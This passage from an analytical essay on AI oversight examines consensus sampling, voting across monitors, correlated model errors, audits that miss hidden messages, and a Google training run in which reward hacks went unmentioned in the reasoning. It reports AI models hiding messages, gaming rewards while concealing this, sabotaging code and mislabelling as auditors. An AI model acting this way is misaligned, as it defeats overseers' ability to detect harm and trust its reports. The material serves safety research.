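Christiano's second assumption fails if a harmful action looks harmless even to an expert who hears the best argument against it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, argue that such cases exist. A model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a vulnerability in a long program, in ways that provably nobody can detect by inspecting the output, so no critic could win an objection.

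Their method, consensus sampling, doesn't try to recognise harm. It combines k models that produce outputs, of which the operator believes at least s to be safe without knowing which. It also has a limit on the number of attempts. They call this limit R too, although it has nothing to do with regret. For a given prompt, the method works as follows:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
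2. It computes the probability that each of the k models would have produced this output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities, divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

Suppose two of three models are safe, so s = 2. The models produce one output with probabilities 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.015 and the average of all three is about 0.0167, so the method accepts this output 90% of the time. The third model also produces an image with a hidden message half the time, while the safe models would each produce it one time in a million. The method accepts this image with a probability of only about six in a million.

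Kalai and colleagues consider an output more trustworthy if several models could easily have produced it. This puts a single brilliant model at a disadvantage, since the others would rarely produce its best outputs. They accept this because the model that stands out could also be malicious. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted when it seemed to be the most elegant option. It later turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

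### Why the risk is limited

Take any output y. In one attempt, the method draws y with a probability equal to the average over all k models, and then accepts it with the ratio in step 3. Multiplying the two cancels the average over all k, so the chance that one attempt returns y is simply

g(y) = average of the s smallest probabilities of y.

Now take any set of unsafe outputs, and call a model's probability of producing one of them its risk. For every output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is at most the average over any particular group of s models, including the s models with the lowest risk. Adding this up over all the unsafe outputs shows that the risk in one attempt is at most the average risk of the s safest models. With at most R attempts,

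risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

The other k − s models can behave in any way, and the operator doesn't have to define which outputs are unsafe. The bound requires no feedback, so it is as good on the first prompt as on the last, but it depends on how the safe models behave on each prompt. An attacker who wants to trigger a backdoor would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training, because a single jailbreak often works on many models.

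The operator also has to run the models and compute their probabilities directly. If the models reported their own probabilities, a deceptive one could always produce the same unsafe output while reporting the same tiny probability for it as the safe models. All the probabilities would then appear equal, and the method would accept every draw of that output.

### Overlap, and the price of abstaining

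The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of attempts and Z is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which equals the sum of g(y) over all possible outputs. If a majority of the models are safe, Z can't fall below a level that depends on the overlap between safe models. The overlap between two models is the sum over all outputs of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

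With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The method then abstains on at most 35% of prompts with 10 attempts, and on at most 1% with 44. The extra attempts add little risk here, because however many the method makes, the risk can never exceed 1/Z times the average risk of the safe models, which is at most 10 times in this case. The limit R matters on prompts where the safe models disagree so much that Z is close to zero.

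Long texts usually create such disagreement. Suppose two safe models each make 200 independent choices between two equally good phrasings. One picks the first phrasing 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice but only about 0.004 for the whole text. If the third model avoids everything the other two might write, the method needs more than 300 attempts for an even chance of producing an answer.

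Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and cite earlier experiments in which language models overlapped little even when trained with identical methods. They suggest steering all the models towards a common distribution. For example, several large models could give short hints to a small model that is unlikely to hide anything, and the small model would then write the answer. They leave the details to future work.

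Their own experiments are small. In one experiment, two safe sources and one unsafe source each generate 64-bit strings, and the unsafe source hides a message of up to 16 bits in secret positions. Across 20,000 trials per setting, the method suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones. The theory predicts this because a safe source produces a particular one-bit message by chance about half the time but almost never produces a particular 16-bit one.

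The other experiment used the image model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two sources generated ordinary images, while the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each of its images. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and on none with four.

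These results are close to the theoretical predictions for this setup of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. But the test was easy, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped perfectly, and the unsafe source did not try to imitate them. With only 30 prompts, the data are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the mechanism works on real image models, not as a test against a capable attacker.

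### One prompt and a million prompts

Suppose the safest s models have an average risk of one in a million on every prompt, and R is 10. The risk per prompt is then at most one in 100,000, so the guarantee allows up to 10 unsafe outputs on average over a million prompts. If each one could be catastrophic, an operator who wants to keep the total risk below 1% needs safe models with an average risk of one in a billion. By the sampling argument in the first section, confirming this for one model would take about three billion tests without a failure, and a deceptive model might behave well in all of them.

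Guarantees per decision and guarantees on the total therefore have opposite weaknesses. The majority rule makes at most four errors however long it is used, but deceptive monitors can choose when those errors happen. They can't do this under consensus sampling, because the risk is low on every prompt and a long record of good behaviour gives them no extra influence. But the expected number of unsafe outputs keeps growing with use, and in this example the limit on that number passes four after 400,000 prompts.

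Information leaks accumulate in the same way. Kalai and colleagues prove that an unsafe model can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of secret information per response, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10. The credit card numbers in the image experiment had 67 bits, so a single response can leak only a small part of one, but the bound doesn't rule out leaking the whole number over 20 responses. Over a million responses, the limit is more than 400 kilobytes, which is enough for many passwords.

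### From producing outputs to judging them

Consensus sampling combines models that produce outputs, whereas monitors judge actions the policy has already chosen. But a judgement is also an output, with only two possible values. Kalai and colleagues note that for such binary decisions, overlap is the same as agreement, so low overlap is much less of a problem.

Suppose 12 of the 16 monitors are sound and the other four are deceptive, so s = 12. If all the sound monitors call an action harmful, at most four monitors call it harmless. The 12 smallest probabilities of "harmless" are then all zero, and the ensemble never allows the action. If all the sound monitors call an action harmless and the four deceptive ones call it harmful, each attempt allows it with probability 2/3 and never blocks it. After five attempts, the chance that the ensemble still abstains is about 0.4%.

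For judgements, a simple vote gives a similar guarantee without abstaining. The ensemble allows an action only if at least nine of the 16 monitors call it harmless. With four deceptive monitors, a harmful action gets through only if at least five of the 12 sound ones are wrong. If the sound monitors miss a harmful action with average probability p, the expected number that miss it is 12p, so the chance that five or more do is at most 12p/5, or 2.4p. This bound holds even if the sound monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

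The vote needs no feedback, and deceptive monitors can't gain influence by building up a good record. But it requires a majority of sound monitors, whereas Hedge needs only one good monitor. And p is the chance that a sound monitor misses the particular action the policy proposes. If the policy finds a kind of harmful action that all the sound monitors misjudge, p is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The next section discusses whether current models share such blind spots.

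Combining monitors' judgements instead of models' outputs also loses the main advantage of consensus sampling, which is that safe models don't have to detect what is hidden in an output. In the image experiment, they only had to be unlikely to produce the image with the hidden number. A monitor that judges the finished image has to find the number, which may be impossible.

An operator could keep this advantage by asking each model for the probability that it would have taken the same action in the policy's place, instead of the probability that the action is harmful. The policy becomes one of the k models, and the ensemble carries out an action only if enough of the others might plausibly have chosen it. This could stop a hidden message that no monitor can detect. But it would also stop most actions that only the policy is capable enough to think of, so the operator would lose much of the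 benefit of a more capable policy.

### Removing abstention

An ensemble that often abstains is of little use to someone who needs an answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (December 2025) therefore proposes reliable consensus sampling, which always returns an output. It makes the same R attempts but keeps the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it takes up to s of the outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the output with the highest sum.

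This adds a second term to the bound:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the final selection returns something unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But this is true only if R is large compared with 1/Z. With Z = 0.1 and R = 10, the factor in front of ρ is 0.35. Even if ρ is only 1%, the second term is 0.35%, or 350 times the original limit of one in 100,000.

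Kalai and colleagues prove that for any rule that never abstains, some choice of safe models and unsafe outputs makes its risk at least 1/Z times the average risk of the safe models. If Z is 0.001, the worst-case factor is at least 1,000. When the safe models don't overlap at all, no rule that always answers can have any guarantee of this kind.

The paper tested both methods on simulated groups of models. The researchers built the safe models' probabilities from three Qwen models and altered them to create the unsafe ones. The "safe rate" is the share of all trials that ended with a response from a safe model, so an abstention counts against it. Subtracting the safe and abstention rates from 100% gives the share of trials that ended with a response from an unsafe model:

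| Setting and method | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority, consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Safe majority, reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe models collude, consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude, reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The reliable version returned far more answers from safe models, and these made up a larger share of its answers. But it also returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models, which makes it the more dangerous choice for an operator with a good fallback. The figures show only which model each answer came from, not whether the answer was harmful.

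An attacker could also exploit the final selection. With two safe models out of three, it favours the output to which any one model gives the highest probability. The unsafe source in the image experiment gave its own image a probability of 1, far higher than an ordinary model gives any particular image. The theory predicts that two attempts will both fail 25% of the time. In eight out of nine of those cases, at least one rejected image contains the hidden number, and the selection rule returns that image. The reliable version would therefore leak the number on about 22% of prompts, where ordinary consensus sampling would abstain.

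*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a compromise that tosses a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or select an output. This halves the second term. Another addition finds the model that gave the highest probability to an answer later found to be unsafe, and excludes that model from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it identified were unsafe. But this again relies on learning from errors, so it can begin only after an unsafe answer has got through and somebody has noticed.

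## Do current AI systems meet the assumptions?

The guarantees for Hedge and SBayes limit harm only if some monitor is accurate when it gives a judgement, monitors abstain when they can't judge, audits reveal the truth, and the policy's behaviour stays visible to the monitors. Research from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to all four conditions, but much of it tested language models on exam questions rather than on monitoring.

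### Do different models make different mistakes?

An operator who uses monitors from several companies hopes that each will catch what the others miss. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, averaged across pairs of models. Random errors would match 13% of the time on the first and 33% on the second, where questions have fewer options.

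More accurate models were more alike. On the second leaderboard, the researchers' regression gives a 60% match for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only about two percentage points on that leaderboard.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure, called CAPA, removes this expected agreement:

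CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The measure of error overlap is 0 for models with independent errors and rises as their mistakes coincide. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

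Exam results are indirect evidence about monitors. A judgement of "harmful" or "harmless" can be wrong in only one way, so the relevant measure is how often two monitors err on the same action, not how often they choose the same wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models agree on a "wrong" answer, and these errors make up a growing share of a model's apparent mistakes as it improves.

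Another test by Kim and colleagues is closer to monitoring. Twenty models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers labelled 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. If the errors of 16 monitors were this strongly correlated, averaging their probabilities would remove only as much noise as averaging about 1.5 independent monitors. The true correlation may be lower, because any quirk in a human rating shifts every model's deviation in the same direction.

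### What shared mistakes do to the comparator

Suppose 1,000 of the million actions are harmful, and each of the 16 monitors misses 10% of them and raises no false alarms. In one case, all their errors are independent. In the other, half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all 16 share, which covers 5% of harmful actions. The average numbers of missed harms are:

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
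|---|---|---|
| Best single monitor | 83 | 88 |
| Majority vote | 0.006 | 50 |
| Missed by all 16 monitors | practically 0 | 50 |

Hedge's guarantee compares the ensemble with its best monitor. Shared errors barely affect that monitor, because its loss doesn't depend on whether the others make the same mistakes. With or without shared errors, Hedge's sharper bound limits the ensemble to roughly 110 missed harms. Shared errors mainly take away the benefit of having the monitors vote.

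These figures assume that the policy's harmful actions are a fair sample. If all 1,000 fall in the shared blind spot, every monitor misses all of them. The comparator's loss rises from 88 to 1,000, and the bound allows 1,077 errors, more than the number of harmful actions. If the monitors' errors were independent, only one harmful action in 10¹⁶ would escape all 16 monitors, so a policy would be very unlikely to propose such an action.

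This weakens the earlier argument for a large set of monitors, because extra monitors don't reduce the comparator's loss in a blind spot they all share. An operator should therefore choose monitors by testing whether they err on different actions, since coming from different companies is only weak evidence that they do. The 5% in the example is only an illustration. Neither study measured how often monitors miss the same harmful actions, and both used models from 2025 or earlier.

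### Do models abstain when they do not know?

If a monitor guesses when it should abstain, its wrong guesses count as losses, and the ensemble receives no signal that the monitor could not judge the case reliably.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this kind of guessing with factual questions. The original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions in six domains, which a language-model agent generated from academic and industry sources. A revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

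incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The lowest is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

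A model can have a high rate even if most of its answers are correct. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is about 57% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%, so answering many questions correctly and abstaining instead of answering incorrectly are separate abilities.

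The figures also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model, but the gap between 2% and 59% probably comes mostly from differences between the tests.

In the earlier example, 15 monitors called 10,000 harmful actions harmless, but the rule of Blanchard and colleagues allowed only 14 of those actions because monitor G abstained. If G instead wrongly called 59% of the actions harmless, all 16 monitors would agree on those 5,900 actions, and the ensemble would allow every one. If G made this mistake on only 4% of the actions, 400 would get through this way.

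A test of factual recall can show that capable models don't reliably abstain by default, but it doesn't measure how often a particular monitor will guess. The hallucination rate leaves out correct guesses. This matters little for names and dates, where a wild guess is almost always wrong, but a random guess between "harmful" and "harmless" is right half the time. A monitor that guessed at random on 74% of the actions it couldn't judge would therefore have a measured hallucination rate of about 59%.

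Noticing a gap in factual knowledge may also be easier than noticing a mistake in interpreting an action. A monitor that misunderstands a command may be confident in its judgement and so not abstain. But an operator can instruct a monitor to abstain when it is unsure, or can ignore any probability too close to 50%. The recall test doesn't measure how well these methods work.

Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which gives models and their developers an incentive to attempt every question. Its own net score adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. That penalty would be too small for a monitor. With only two possible judgements, the more likely one has at least a 50% chance of being right, so guessing never lowers the expected score. The operator would have to subtract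 99 points for each error to make abstaining the better choice whenever a monitor is less than 99% sure.

A monitor trained on the loss used in the specialist theorems could avoid all loss by always abstaining.

### Harm that an audit cannot find

A regret bound applies to the losses the operator records. If an auditor examines a harmful action and finds nothing wrong, the operator records it as harmless. Every monitor that allowed the action then gets a loss of zero, and any monitor that correctly raised an alarm gets the loss for a false block.

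Better auditors would not solve this for some kinds of harm. Kalai and colleagues cite results by Zamir and by de Witt and colleagues on messages hidden in the output of generative models. Without the secret key, outputs with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as ordinary outputs in the idealised version of Zamir's scheme, and no feasible computation can tell the two apart in the practical version.

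An auditor who sees only the output must therefore flag ordinary outputs and outputs with hidden messages at practically the same rate. If the auditor flags 1% of ordinary images, they will also flag about 1% of images with hidden messages. In the image experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a decoder recovered the complete hidden number from all 150 images that contained one, although the images looked ordinary.

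They cite Cohen's 1987 result that detecting viruses is computationally intractable as evidence that flaws planted in software are hard to detect. This is a weaker obstacle for an operator, because it rules out a general method but not finding a particular flaw. The operator can also insist on programs simple enough to check. Rewriting a text can often destroy a hidden message that nobody has detected. But neither precaution lets the operator determine which monitors were right.

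Suppose one monitor correctly flags 1,000 actions that contain hidden messages because it has information the auditors lack, such as the probabilities used in consensus sampling. Another monitor labels them all harmless. If the auditors find nothing, the first monitor has 1,000 recorded errors and the second has none. Hedge then gives the better monitor less than a hundredth of the other's weight.

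Each false label can add up to 2 to the ensemble's true regret, by making the ensemble's loss look 1 too small and the comparator's 1 too large. With 1,000 false labels, the limit on Hedge's regret rises from 1,177 to 3,177. Rules that rely on a perfect monitor are even more fragile, because a single false label can eliminate that monitor.

The simple plan of having auditors check 1% of actions and halting at the first harm they find also depends on how reliably they recognise harm. If they recognise only half the harmful actions they examine, the upper limit on the average number that go undetected before the halt rises from 99 to 199. If they recognise 1%, it rises to 9,999, and if they recognise none, there is no limit.

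### When the auditor is another model

AI auditors add the problem of shared mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, a judge marked a wrong answer correct whenever the judge would have given the same answer. Judges therefore tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. They estimated similarity from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which could explain much of this, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

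In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the bias. Proving that would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable. Even so, an operator has good reason to avoid an auditor closely related to the policy or the monitors, because it may confirm their mistakes.

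A model could also give false labels deliberately. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and gave wrong labels while acting as autonomous agents. Case studies can show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often an AI auditor would do this.

### Reasoning that changes under pressure

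Some monitors, including the one OpenAI uses for its coding agents, read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Their accuracy depends on whether the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here, also called a reward hack, is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the start of the run with the end:

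- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features typical of hacks became 26% more common in the solutions.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model.

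If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. An operator who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

The same change would weaken a regret bound. Suppose the best monitor catches a harmful action exactly when the reasoning mentions it, and never raises a false alarm. At the run's initial rate, it would miss 112 of 1,000 harmful actions, and Hedge's sharper bound would limit the ensemble to about 140 errors. At the final rate, the monitor would miss 364 and the limit would be about 412. These figures only illustrate how much the bound depends on visible reasoning, because shortcuts in training may differ from deliberate harm. If all 16 monitors rely on that reasoning, they get worse together, so shifting weight between them doesn't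 help.

The change doesn't require an intention to deceive, because training favours whatever avoids the penalty. An operator who trains the policy on the ensemble's decisions can therefore accidentally turn the policy into an adaptive opponent. The effect stays in the trained model, so starting a fresh copy for each task doesn't remove it. The policy-regret bounds for opponents with short memories are therefore hard to rely on. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

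Avoiding such penalties doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is informative. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model on the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. An operator may depend on visible reasoning for months before anyone tests whether the model can control it, though having that control doesn't show that a model uses it to hide anything.

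### The assumptions and the evidence

| Assumption | Theorem that needs it | Consequence if false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some monitor is accurate on the actions it judges | Hedge and SBayes, whose limits start from the comparator's loss | The limit can exceed the number of harmful actions | Kim and colleagues and Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that models share mistakes, especially accurate models. Neither tested monitors on harmful actions. |
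| A monitor abstains when it can't judge | The weighted rule of Blanchard and colleagues | The ensemble follows wrong guesses instead of using the fallback | Artificial Analysis found hallucination rates as low as 4%, and Artificial Analysis found rates up to 59%, but on factual questions. |
| Audits reveal whether an action was harmful | Hedge with random queries, and all rules that rely on a perfect monitor | Harm goes unrecorded, and correct alarms count as errors | Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that inspecting outputs can't reveal some hidden messages. |
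| The policy's reasoning stays informative | Hedge's sharper bound, if the best monitor reads the reasoning | The comparator's loss rises, and several monitors may deteriorate together | Google found that unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks in one small run. |
| The policy's reactions depend only on recent decisions | The policy-regret bound of Arora and colleagues | Policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of actions | The run that Dragan and Popa describe suggests that penalties can change a policy through training, and such changes outlast any one task. |
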